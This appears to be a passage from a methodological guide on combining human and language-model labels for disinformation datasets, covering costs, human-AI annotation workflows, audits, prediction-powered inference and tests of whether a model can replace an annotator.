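Weighting the labels makes more sense when a training set mixes careful human labels with cheap model labels, because their error rates differ widely. In the averaging argument behind the noise rule, the best weight for a label is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of its source. A source that is wrong 10% of the time would get a weight of 0.8, and one that is wrong 30% of the time would get 0.4.

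If a team weights six annotators by how well they agree with one another, and five share a mistake, the sixth gets the lowest weight despite being right. Language models often share mistakes, so weighting several teacher models this way may favour the wrong ones. Basing the weights on agreement with a gold set is safer.

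## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A team that can pay for some human labels can usually afford a model label for every item, so it mainly has to decide which items people should spend time on. Projects commonly divide the work in one of five ways.

| Division of work | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts every label and people correct the drafts | A label for every item that a person has approved | People tend to accept the draft |
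| A model keeps the labels it is sure of and people label the rest | Model labels on easy items, human labels on doubtful ones | Nobody checks the model's confident mistakes |
| A model finds likely cases and people label those | Human labels on a set rich in the rare category | Nobody sees the cases the model missed |
| The classifier picks the items it is least sure of and people label them | A small human-labelled training set | The gain over random picking may be tiny |
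| People label everything and a model looks for mistakes | Human labels, some of them corrected | Mistakes that people and the model share stay in |

### The cost of a mixed project

A mixed project pays for model labels, for human labels on some share of the items, and for a gold set:

cost = (items × model price) + (items × share sent to people × human price) + (gold items × human price)

Take 25,000 items and the prices that Hakimi and colleagues reported for German TikTok comments, which were $0.001 for a model label and $0.083 for a human one. If people label a tenth of the items and a gold set of 1,200, the project costs

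25,000 × $0.001 + 2,500 × $0.083 + 1,200 × $0.083 = $25 + $207.50 + $99.60 = $332

Human labels for all 25,000 items would cost $2,075, but the real saving from the mixed project is somewhat smaller than this suggests. At the study's price of about five cents per judgement, the mixed project costs about $375, including several judgements for each gold item, while a single human judgement on every item costs about $1,276.

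The sums look very different for verdicts on truth. AVeriTeC paid €8.94 for each claim that its annotators checked against the web. At that price, and counting a dollar of model fees as a euro, the mixed project costs

€25 + 2,500 × €8.94 + 1,200 × €8.94 = €33,103

Having people label every claim would cost €223,500. In the mixed project, people account for 92% of the cost at crowd prices and 99.9% at AVeriTeC's price. A model would also need to search for evidence to judge these claims, at about 20 cents each by the earlier calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra. That adds about $4,900, which still leaves people at 87% of the total. Halving the share of claims sent to people saves €11,175, so choosing those claims better would save far more than using a cheaper model.

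### The model drafts and people correct

In this design, a model proposes a label for each item, and a person sees both and accepts or changes the label. The person makes the final decision, so the result looks like a dataset labelled entirely by people. Teams choose this design because approving a label seems quicker than choosing one.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested that assumption on a related task with 410 crowd workers. The workers marked themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly from a New York series about vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people read each of 200 New York excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's proposed themes as a plain list, as a list identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

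Crowd workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed themes when they couldn't see the proposals and 81% to 87% when they could. The notice about AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Workers also took longer with the proposals, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the proposals. If correcting the model's labels takes as long as labelling unaided, the 25,000-item project pays for every human label plus every model label.

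The workers were still paying attention. They failed checks of their understanding about as often with proposals as without, and they felt more confident in their answers. But their labels moved towards the model's. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided crowd's labels, and the same labels had an F1 of 0.79 when scored against those of the crowd that had seen its proposals. This shift also affected the findings. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data, and workers with GPT-4's list found 19.

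The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided workers agreed only poorly to moderately with one another, and a model that is better than the crowd would improve training labels by moving people's choices towards its own. But the assisted labels are useless for testing the model that proposed them, and higher agreement among annotators who saw the same proposals is little evidence that they are right. Experts might also be less swayed by the proposals than crowd workers.

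Annotators who check facts might rely less on a draft label because they can look for evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Both tendencies are undesirable in a reviewer, and they can occur together, since a person can stop searching early and still hold on to a first impression.

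One remedy is to hide the model's draft label until the annotator has chosen one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of what texts reveal about their writers, annotators saw the model's answer only after making their own first judgement. This keeps the first judgement independent of the model but saves no time, because the person labels every item from scratch.

*When Hate Meets Facts* describes a way to keep labels independent and still save work. One expert and an open-weight model, OLMo2-32B, each labelled 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum as check-worthy, unimportant or not factual. For the 754 claims they disagreed on, a second expert saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and chose a final label. The second expert agreed with the first expert on 78% of these claims and with the model on 18%, and chose the third label for the rest.

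The experts made 2,369 judgements, about half of the 4,918 needed for a fully human version. That version had three people label every claim and a fourth break ties. The final labels of the two versions had a kappa of 0.80, but the first expert's labels went into both, which raises the agreement. The first expert's label was also the final one for 1,450 of the 1,615 claims. The model matched only 62% of the final labels, so it was mainly useful for choosing which claims got a second look, and it chose nearly half of them. Nobody checked a label when the first expert and the model agreed, so any mistake they shared went uncorrected.

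X's Community Notes are another version of this design. Users write the notes and rate one another's, and X shows only those that enough raters find helpful. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, studied 30,791 notes on health posts. The first note on a post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear, and raters took a median of 7.2 more hours to reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. The researchers tried having a model write notes from sources a person supplied, and having the model find the sources as well.

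The test used 1,268 past notes, half of which raters had found helpful and half unhelpful. Two judge models assessed whether each note was relevant, accurate and helpful. Notes by OpenAI's o3 passed 64% of the time with human sources and 81% with its own, compared with 39% for the human notes. The 39% is low because the test deliberately included notes that raters had found unhelpful. On the half where raters had found the human note helpful, o3 passed 87% of the time with human sources and 92% with its own, compared with 73% for the human notes. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse than people on that half.

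Three annotators who compared 100 pairs of notes, without knowing who had written them, also preferred o3's in 87% of comparisons. They may have been influenced by o3's fluent writing, which weakens the evidence that its notes are better. About a quarter of the notes that X's raters had found helpful failed the judge models' checks for relevance and accuracy, and the researchers conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over correct content.

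A model's draft can shorten only the first part of the delay, since people still have to rate the note. The researchers want people to verify the evidence before any note appears, because people may approve a mistake that is stated confidently. They suggest having moderators check specific passages from the sources instead of approving a finished text. People are still better at finding some evidence. For one post praising Kenya's new health insurance scheme, a person cited a source reporting delays in registration and claims, while o3 cited a general overview.

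### The model keeps what it is sure of

In this design, the model labels every item and a program measures the model's confidence in each label. Labels with confidence above a cut-off go straight into the dataset, and people label the remaining items. How well this works depends on whether the model's confidence is low on the items it labels wrongly.

Suppose a model mislabels 4,000 of 25,000 items, or 16%, and people relabel 2,500 of the items without making any mistakes. If the program picks those items at random, people correct about 400 mistakes and the error rate falls to 14.4%. If half of the chosen items are wrong, they correct 1,250 and the rate falls to 11%. Even if the program chose only mislabelled items, relabelling a tenth of the dataset would still leave an error rate of 6%.

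An early version came from Li and colleagues in 2023, under the name CoAnnotating. They asked the ChatGPT of the time about each item in seven different ways, including a true/false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question that suggested an answer. They then measured how much the seven answers varied with a quantity called entropy, where p is the share of answers that gave a particular label:

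entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all labels)

Seven identical answers give 0, a split of six to one gives 0.41, and a split of four to three gives 0.68. ChatGPT's labels stood for the items with the lowest entropy and human labels for the others. The researchers trained the same classifier on each mixture and tested it on human labels. These are its macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for two of the six tasks:

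| Share labelled by ChatGPT | News topic, random split | News topic, split by entropy | Stance on abortion, random split | Stance on abortion, split by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2 | 88.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.4 | 53.9 | 58.2 |
| 40% | 85.8 | 88.2 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| 60% | 79.8 | 87.4 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| 100% | 82.6 | 82.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

For news topics, ChatGPT could do 40% of the labelling without lowering quality. For stance, using any share of model labels lowered the score. ChatGPT had trouble with items that included sarcasm and unfinished sentences, such as a tweet whose author wrote only that they opposed something "as a former fetus". Disinformation posts are often written like this. Current models are much better, so the percentages are out of date, but model labels probably still work better for easy tasks than for interpretive ones.

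The researchers also asked ChatGPT to state its confidence from 0 to 1, which worked less well. It gave 94.3% of the news items a confidence of at least 0.8, so the scores barely separated good labels from bad. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, its more confident labels matched the human labels less often than its less confident ones. Wojtczak and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was informative about content but not about intent, so a team should test stated confidence on its own task before using it to allocate work.

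Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either. ChatGPT nearly always repeated its answer, so most items had an entropy of 0. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, even the least consistent model gave the same label all three times on more than 70% of claims, yet the best model's kappa with the first expert was only 0.37.

Human checks are a safer way to set the cut-off. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts evaluate a sample of a model's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The method then finds a rule that releases as many answers as possible while keeping their error rate below a set limit, and sends the rest to experts. The researchers also work out how many evaluations this takes. The sample adds to the cost of human labelling, but without it the error rate of the released answers can only be guessed.

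Several models can also vote on which labels to accept without human review. In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several models propose which values, such as security or fairness, people and institutions in the news expressed. They accepted proposals on which the models strongly agreed. A second model check compared the doubtful ones with the evidence in the article, and people reviewed only what this check left unresolved. The dataset has 168,061 labels, far more than people could have reviewed. If the models misunderstood a value in the same way, their agreement would have let the error into the data without further checks.

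For fact-checking, the evidence favours this design over drafting. Agarwal and colleagues worked out from their experiment that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases added almost nothing, so a team can leave it out and avoid the risk that people defer to it.

The items left for people are harder than average, because models and people tend to struggle with the same texts, as they did in the 14 political science projects. People will take longer on these items and agree less, so a price measured on a random sample is too low. The labelling can be divided the same way after training, with a classifier in place of the language model, but people would then miss the confident mistakes that classifiers trained on model labels tend to make.

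### The model finds candidates for people to label

Random sampling wastes most human labels when false posts are rare. A language model can instead read the whole collection first and select the posts that look false for people to label. This produces a small labelled set with many false posts.

*Beyond Binary Detection* used language models to choose which Reddit posts on cancer experts would label for its test set. Qwen, an open-weight model, flagged 1,813 of 134,213 posts as misinformation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged those posts and an equal number that Qwen had rejected. All three agreed with Qwen on 369 of its 1,813 candidates. Two specialists in cancer care labelled 200 of these 369 and 200 posts that all the models had rejected, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. They found 161 posts with misinformation among the 400. If about 1.3% of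 all posts contain misinformation, the share that the study's two final models agreed on, finding 161 by random sampling would have taken about 12,500 expert labels.

Nobody looked at the other 1,444 candidates. Some were presumably false alarms, and others were ambiguous posts, which are common in this material and on which four models rarely agree. Even the two specialists sometimes disagreed, for example about a post asking whether a bath in Epsom salts would help an inflamed prostate, which could be a harmless question or the start of a rumour. The researchers acknowledge that their method may leave out many ambiguous posts.

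That makes the test easier than the real task. On the test posts, F1 was 0.896 when both final models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had to flag a post and 0.888 when either one was enough. On the full collection, the stricter rule selected 1,730 posts and the looser one 4,883. The test set therefore gives little guidance on the choice that most affects the final count.

People also never see the posts that the model wrongly rejects. The specialists' labels had a kappa of 0.78 with the labels that the models had agreed on, which suggests that about 158 of the 200 agreed positives contained misinformation, as did two to four of the 200 agreed negatives. If 1% to 2% of the roughly 132,400 posts that Qwen rejected also contained misinformation, that would be 1,300 to 2,600 posts, about as many as Qwen flagged in total. This estimate rests on a handful of posts and could be several times too high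 or too low, but it casts doubt on the 98% recall that GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash reached on this test set. Four other models had already found nearly all the misinformation in the set, so GPT-4o and Gemini may find a much smaller share of the misinformation that those four missed.

Hakimi and colleagues' topic filter has the same gap. GPT-5.2 found no mistakes in the 500 rejected comments it rechecked, but the filter could still have been wrong about 0.6% of the 252,000 comments it rejected, or about 1,500.

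People also need to check the candidates. In Hakimi and colleagues' sample, annotators confirmed only 49% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile when asked a single question, and 61% of those it had marked when asked two. Without this check, up to about half of the "hostile" examples in the training set would not have been hostile in the annotators' view.

### The classifier chooses what people label

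In active learning, the classifier being trained picks the items for people to label. The team starts with a few human labels, trains the classifier on them and has it score the unlabelled pool. People label the items it is least certain about, the team retrains it, and the cycle repeats. With two categories, the least certain items are those with scores near 0.5. Labelling a borderline post is meant to improve the classifier more than labelling one it already sorts correctly.

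Hakimi and colleagues tested this on their TikTok comments, starting from 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. The 530 human labels would cost about $44. They tried four rules for picking comments, two based on the classifier's uncertainty and two on the variety of the comments chosen, and compared them with picking at random. They already had labels for the whole pool and revealed each one when its comment was picked, so the test did not capture any change in the annotators' standards between rounds.

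No rule reliably beat random picking. The best rule, picking the comments with the highest entropy, reached an average macro-F1 of 0.707 with human labels after the tenth round, compared with 0.691 for random picking and 0.732 with all 3,800 human labels. It was ahead in most comparisons, so the gain may be real, but it is small. Neither of the two rules based on variety consistently beat random picking.

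Part of the explanation is that a language model had already filtered the comments by topic. More than a fifth of those left were hostile, so a random sample contained plenty of examples. Active learning could help much more on an unfiltered feed where 1% of posts are false, because it might pick out rare posts that random sampling would miss. The researchers caution that their result may not apply to such feeds.

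Price is the bigger problem for this design. GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool for less than the 530 human labels would cost, and its labels produced better classifiers. Active learning now makes sense mainly where language models label badly, as they may with claims that need evidence. Because a classifier chose the items, they can't serve as a gold set or be used to estimate how common disinformation is. They may also be less suitable for training a different classifier if the team later switches.

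### The model looks for mistakes in human labels

The last design starts from a dataset that people have already labelled. A model labels it again, and experts review the items where the two disagree strongly. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another. The closest to disinformation work is VitaminC, a fact verification dataset. The procedure ran as follows:

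1. Four language models, including GPT-4, labelled each item under four differently worded prompts.
2. A program took the probability that each model assigned to each label and averaged it over all 16 combinations.
3. The program picked out the items where the average favoured a different label from the original one.
4. Two of the researchers judged those items without seeing either label, and discussed the ones on which they differed.

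In a sample of 160 VitaminC items, the models flagged 28 human labels as possible mistakes, and experts decided that 13 of them were, or 8.1% of the sample. The rates in the other three datasets ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%. The experts found about one mistake for every two flagged items they read, whereas they would have had to read about twelve items chosen at random to find one.

The models' confidence also helps settle disputes. When their average probability for the new label exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human mistakes. This measure uses the model's internal probabilities rather than its answer when asked how sure it is, and some companies don't give customers those probabilities. Nearly a third of these disputes still went in favour of the original label, so a person should decide whenever the item belongs to a test set.

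Automatic correction may be good enough for training data. Without expert review, the researchers deleted or reversed the labels that conflicted with the models' confident predictions, then retrained a classifier. Its score rose by up to 4%, and reversing worked better than deleting when the confidence threshold was high. Making the same changes to randomly chosen labels brought no such gain. Mistakes were unusually common in the four datasets, so correcting a cleaner dataset would help less.

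Correcting the test labels also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while DeBERTa, a smaller classifier trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Some of this change is a real correction, but some may reflect the bias, described earlier, from rechecking only the items on which people and models disagree.

The design is particularly useful for finding cases that people overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt*, the model flagged an Italian comment, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", as a sign that the writer was vegetarian, which annotators had failed to do. People who read hundreds of posts miss things, and having a model reread the posts they marked as harmless costs little.

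### Crowd workers who use language models

All five designs assume that a human label records a human judgement. Nahum and colleagues cite research showing that crowd workers increasingly use language models for help. A team may then pay 8.3 cents for a label that a model could have supplied for a tenth of a cent. The larger problem is that the crowd labels are no longer independent of the model. Agreement between the "human" gold set and the model rises without the model being any more accurate, and a model used to find mistakes in crowd labels is partly checking its own answers.

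Workers who only glance at a chatbot's suggestion are in much the same position as the assisted group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, and comprehension questions won't reveal that they are doing so. Workers are also much more tempted to take shortcuts at AVeriTeC's €8.94 a label than at eight cents. So for the gold set at least, it is worth paying annotators whom the team knows and can supervise.

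## Checking and correcting model labels with a small human sample

After a language model has labelled 25,000 posts, nobody knows how many of the labels are wrong. The simplest way to find out is an audit, in which people label a random sample of the posts and the team compares their labels with the model's.

The number of posts to audit depends on how precise the estimate must be. The sizes below come from the simple formula for the 95% margin of error, used earlier for recall, and apply to a share such as the model's error rate or the prevalence of false posts.

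| Margin of error | Posts to audit if the share is near 50% | Posts to audit if the share is near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 380 | 140 |
| ±3 points | 1,070 | 380 |
| ±2 points | 2,400 | 860 |
| ±1 point | 9,600 | 3,460 |

An audit of 1,000 posts has nearly the same margin of error whether the collection holds 25,000 posts or 25 million. Recall is measured only on the false posts, so if 9% of posts are false, an audit of 1,000 contains about 90 of them and measures recall only to within about 10 points.

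### Drawing the sample and hiding the model's answer

The team has to draw the sample at random, not pick posts that look suspicious. Suppose the model flags 5,000 of the 25,000 posts as false, and the team audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged posts. People find that 300 of the flagged posts and 10 of the unflagged ones are false. That is 31% of the audited posts, but flagged posts made up half of the audit and only a fifth of the collection. The team can correct for this because it knows the odds. Each flagged post had a one in ten chance of selection, so it stands for 10 posts, and each unflagged post stands for 40:

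(300 × 10 + 10 × 40) ÷ 25,000 = 13.6%

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it works whenever every post had a known chance of selection above zero. It can't correct an audit in which a moderator chose the posts by judgement, or one that left out every post the model labelled with high confidence.

The auditors also have to label without seeing the model's answer. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions mostly adopted them, so an audit that showed the model's answers would hide many of its mistakes. The second expert's review in *When Hate Meets Facts* can't measure an error rate either, because it covered only disputed claims.

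### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

An error rate doesn't settle whether the model is good enough, since people make mistakes too. A fairer standard is whether the model does as well as one more person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three people to label the same random items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It runs as follows:

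1. Set one person aside, say annotator A.
2. For each item, work out what share of the other people chose the same label as A, and what share chose the same label as the model.
3. Find the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as A's, and the proportion on which A's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from A's proportion, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
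5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's proportion exceeds A's reduced one by more than luck would explain.
6. Repeat this for every other person, with a stricter threshold for significance, because several tests give several chances of a lucky result.
7. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items, the model matches the other annotators better than annotator A does on 8, A matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 80. The model does at least as well as A on a proportion of 0.88 of the items, and A does at least as well as the model on 0.92. With the crowd allowance of 0.1, the model has to beat 0.92 minus 0.1, or 0.82. It does so by 0.06, but the standard error is about 0.045, so the result could be due to chance. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the model wins clearly on the same labels. With 400 items in the same proportions,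 it would win even with the allowance of 0.1.

The outcome therefore depends partly on the allowance that the team chooses. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so the standard for the model is loosest on the most demanding tasks. A team should set the allowance before seeing any results and publish it along with the agreement among its annotators.

The basic version of the test has a serious flaw for rare categories because it can pass a program that never detects them. Suppose 9 of 100 posts are false and three experts label all of them correctly. A program that always answers "not false" ties with each expert on 91 posts and loses on 9. With an allowance of 0.2, it passes. Calderon and colleagues found the same problem in ratings of news summaries, where 89% of items had the top score and a model that mostly gave that score passed. They propose weighting each item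 by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 9 false posts then count as much as the other 91 together, and the program fails. But by their formula, the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 33, so a team looking for rare posts needs several hundred items or a sample with extra false posts.

A variant of the test suits small organisations that have one trusted fact-checker. The fact-checker and some non-experts label the sample, and the test compares how often the model matches the fact-checker with how often each non-expert does.

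The original version of the test needs the same people to label every item, which crowd platforms rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within a margin of the all-human value. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.31, the margin is 0.069 and alpha with the model's labels has to stay above about 0.24.

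The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35.3%. The figure rises to 47.3% if a model can pass with any one of up to five prompting methods, but some of those extra passes will be luck. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. Human labels for persuasiveness had an alpha of 0.31, and replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to 0.18 at best. Persuasiveness is probably the closest of these tasks to judging propaganda.

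If a model could pass the test, about 100 items were often enough to show it. Three labels on each of 100 items cost $15 at roughly five cents a judgement, or €750 for verdicts that take a web search, at about €2.50 per pass as in AVeriTeC. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. In the election study by Wang and colleagues, the crowd workers' alpha was below 0.2 on satire and speculation, so passing the test on those two would be little evidence that a model labels them well.

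Whether a model passes also depends on who the annotators are. If they believe a falsehood about a vaccine and the model treats it as true, the model passes.

### Correcting the model's count

A team that wants to know how common false posts are can do better than choose between the model's labels and the human ones. The model's count uses every post but is biased, while the audit is unbiased but small. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. With 1 for "false" and 0 for "not false", the estimate is

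corrected share = (model's average over all posts) + (average of human label − model label over the audited posts)

The second part measures how far the model's count is off, and adding it removes the bias. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ audited posts + variance of the model's labels ÷ all posts)

Suppose 9% of a collection of 25,000 posts are false, and people label a random sample of 1,000 that matches the collection exactly. They find 90 false posts. The model misses 30 of these and wrongly flags 60 others, so it flags 120 posts in the sample, or 12%, and the same share of the whole collection. The average difference between the human and model labels is (30 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or −3 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 12% gives a corrected share of 9%.

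Anyone who trusted the model's labels alone would have reported 12% with a margin of 0.4 points, which is precise and wrong. But the correction has a cost. The variance of the differences is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.0891 ÷ 1,000 + 0.1056 ÷ 25,000) = 0.019

That is 1.9 points, while the 1,000 human labels alone give 1.8. The team would have done slightly better to ignore the model.

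If the model raises only 20 false alarms and misses 10 false posts, the variance of the differences drops to 0.0299 and the margin to 1.1 points. Getting that margin from human labels alone would take about 2,450 labels, so the model saves 1,450. Those would cost about $120 at Hakimi and colleagues' price for hostile comments and almost €13,000 at AVeriTeC's price for verdicts.

The weaker model is right on 91% of posts, as is a program that labels every post "not false". As a rule of thumb, this form of the correction helps only if the model makes fewer mistakes than there are false posts. In a feed where 1% of posts are false, the model would have to mislabel fewer than about 1% of posts.

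Later versions avoid the loss by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, as in *PPI++* (2023):

corrected share = (human average in the audit) + weight × (model's average over all posts − model's average in the audit)

A weight of 0 leaves the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The program picks the weight from the data according to how closely the two sets of labels follow each other. In the worked cases the best weights are about 0.45 and 0.76:

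| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses in 1,000 posts | 60 and 30 | 20 and 10 |
| Margin, human labels alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Margin, original correction | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Margin, weighted correction | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Even the weaker model is useful once its labels have the right weight. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the guarantee to audits that deliberately sample some groups more heavily, such as the one with 500 flagged and 500 unflagged posts. The paper's method produces intervals that are never wider than those from methods without model labels.

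All of this assumes the auditors worked without seeing the model's answers. If they had seen the weaker model's labels and accepted half of its mistakes, the correction would have been only −1.5 points. The team would have reported 10.5% with a margin of 1.4 points, an interval that excludes the true 9%.

### Letting the models choose which posts to audit

A random audit uses many human labels on posts that the model obviously got right. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that directs human labels to the items where they are most informative. Three cheap models score every item as it arrives. Once people have labelled at least 30 randomly chosen items, a program learns to predict the human label from the models' scores and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Each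 new item's chance of human review is then proportional to that uncertainty, and never zero. The method weights the human labels by the inverse of those chances, combines them with the models' scores and updates its confidence interval after each item.

One test estimated the share of misinformation in a collection of news headlines with known human labels. The three models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The method needed 616 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the strongest competing method, which also chooses items adaptively.

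Both numbers look high beside the simple formula, which requires only 380 random human labels, and no model, for the same width at this collection's prevalence of 55%. Gao and colleagues' method needs more labels because its intervals stay valid however often the team checks the result. The simple formula's margin holds only if the team fixes the sample size in advance. If the team keeps checking and stops when it likes the interval, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues' method also has a version for a fixed budget, which gives narrower intervals. In simulated data, 2,000 human labels gave an interval 3.4 points wide with this version, compared with 4.4 points for random human labels alone by the simple formula.

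In their simulations, the popular shortcut of auditing the items on which the models disagreed worked markedly worse than auditing at random. Auditing the items on which the models were undecided worked about as well as random auditing. Sending disputed posts to people may still be a good way to correct their labels, but it is a poor way to estimate a total.

The method relies on human labels being correct and on the mix of posts staying the same over time. Neither is a safe assumption for disinformation. In Guan's study of Reddit posts, the mix changed fairly abruptly about every six months, so a team that tracks prevalence over a long period should start a new audit periodically.

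### What the correction leaves in place

These methods correct estimates, such as the prevalence of false posts or the accuracy of a classifier, but not individual labels. For the weaker model, the corrected share of false posts is right, but about 1,500 of the 25,000 posts are still wrongly labelled false, and another 750 are false posts that the model missed. The audit found 90 of these 2,250 mistakes, so a classifier trained on the labels still learns from the other 2,160.

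Researchers can use the mistakes found in an audit to revise the prompt, but they then need to audit the new labels on a new sample, because the revised prompt has been fitted to the mistakes in the old one.

### Research conclusions that change with the model

Many projects label posts to compare groups, for instance to learn whether one party's supporters share more falsehoods than another's. Suppose that 9% of posts are false in each of two groups of 1,000 posts, but the model flags 9% in one group and 12% in the other, because members of the second group talk more about a subject that triggers false alarms. A standard test would then show a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03) that doesn't exist.

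Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusions change when model labels replace human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including COVID-19 misinformation, fake news and the factuality of news outlets. Eighteen models labelled the texts under five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

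Conclusions drawn from the strongest models' labels were wrong about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models' labels about 50%. These figures average the rate of false findings with the rate of missed or reversed ones. Choosing conclusions at random would give an error rate of 62.5%, so even the strongest models only halved that rate. Missing a real difference was the more common mistake, at 31% to 59% depending on the model's size. When the labels did show a real difference in the right direction, the estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

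The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close a result was to the threshold for significance, and error rates near the threshold approached 70%. The risk also varied by task. It was 5% for recognising humour and above 65% for classifying ideology or framing under some settings. How well a model's labels matched the human ones explained only 8% of the variation that the analysis could account for, and prompt design explained less than 1%. Agreement between the human annotators did not predict the risk.

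By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher who wanted a particular result could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse a real difference in 68.3% of cases. The 94.4% is less surprising given that there were about 90 combinations to try. With a 5% chance of a false finding in each, at least one would turn up 99% of the time if the combinations were independent. The result is still a good reason to distrust a study that reports one prompt without saying how many its researchers tried.

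The figures probably overstate the danger today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. A second team of human annotators would also have changed some conclusions near the threshold. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which their annotators disagreed, which made the labelling easier than it is in practice.

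They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to guard against wrong conclusions. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference brought false findings down to the intended rate, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This would be expected if the uncorrected results looked precise because they used thousands of labels, some of which were wrong. Even 1,000 human labels with no model labels left an overall risk of error of about 20%.

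Their advice depends on which mistake would be worse. For a new discovery, where a false finding does the most harm, they recommend using only human labels. When people can't label enough examples, or missing a real difference is the main worry, they suggest choosing the model carefully and applying a correction. In every case they want researchers to register the model and prompt before the analysis and to report every combination they tried. For a disinformation project, registering the prompt is free and removes the temptation to keep adjusting it until one side looks worse.

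### Model labels as a test set

Testing a classifier on labels from the same model that labelled its training data is circular, because the test measures how well the classifier reproduces that model's labels. A team with 25,000 model labels and 1,000 human ones may do this because the model-labelled set is larger.

The weaker model from the worked cases shows how badly this can go. Classifier A copies the model perfectly, and classifier B is right about every post. The table gives their F1 scores on the 1,000 audited posts:

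| | Tested on model labels | Tested on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, a perfect copy of the model | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Classifier B, right about every post | 0.57 | 1.00 |

A team that had only the model's labels would reject the perfect classifier. Raza and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they compared fake news detectors, because they tested each detector on labels from the same source as its training data.

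Having a different language model label the test set doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Any errors the second model shares with the teacher would count as correct answers.

Human test labels can also lose their independence if a team uses them to develop the classifier. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a model and to correct its estimates makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. The same problem applies to posts that a team used as examples in its prompt, to revise the prompt or to choose among models. Pangakis and Wolken set aside 250 items for adjusting prompts, and a team that does the same needs a separate, unused sample for the audit.

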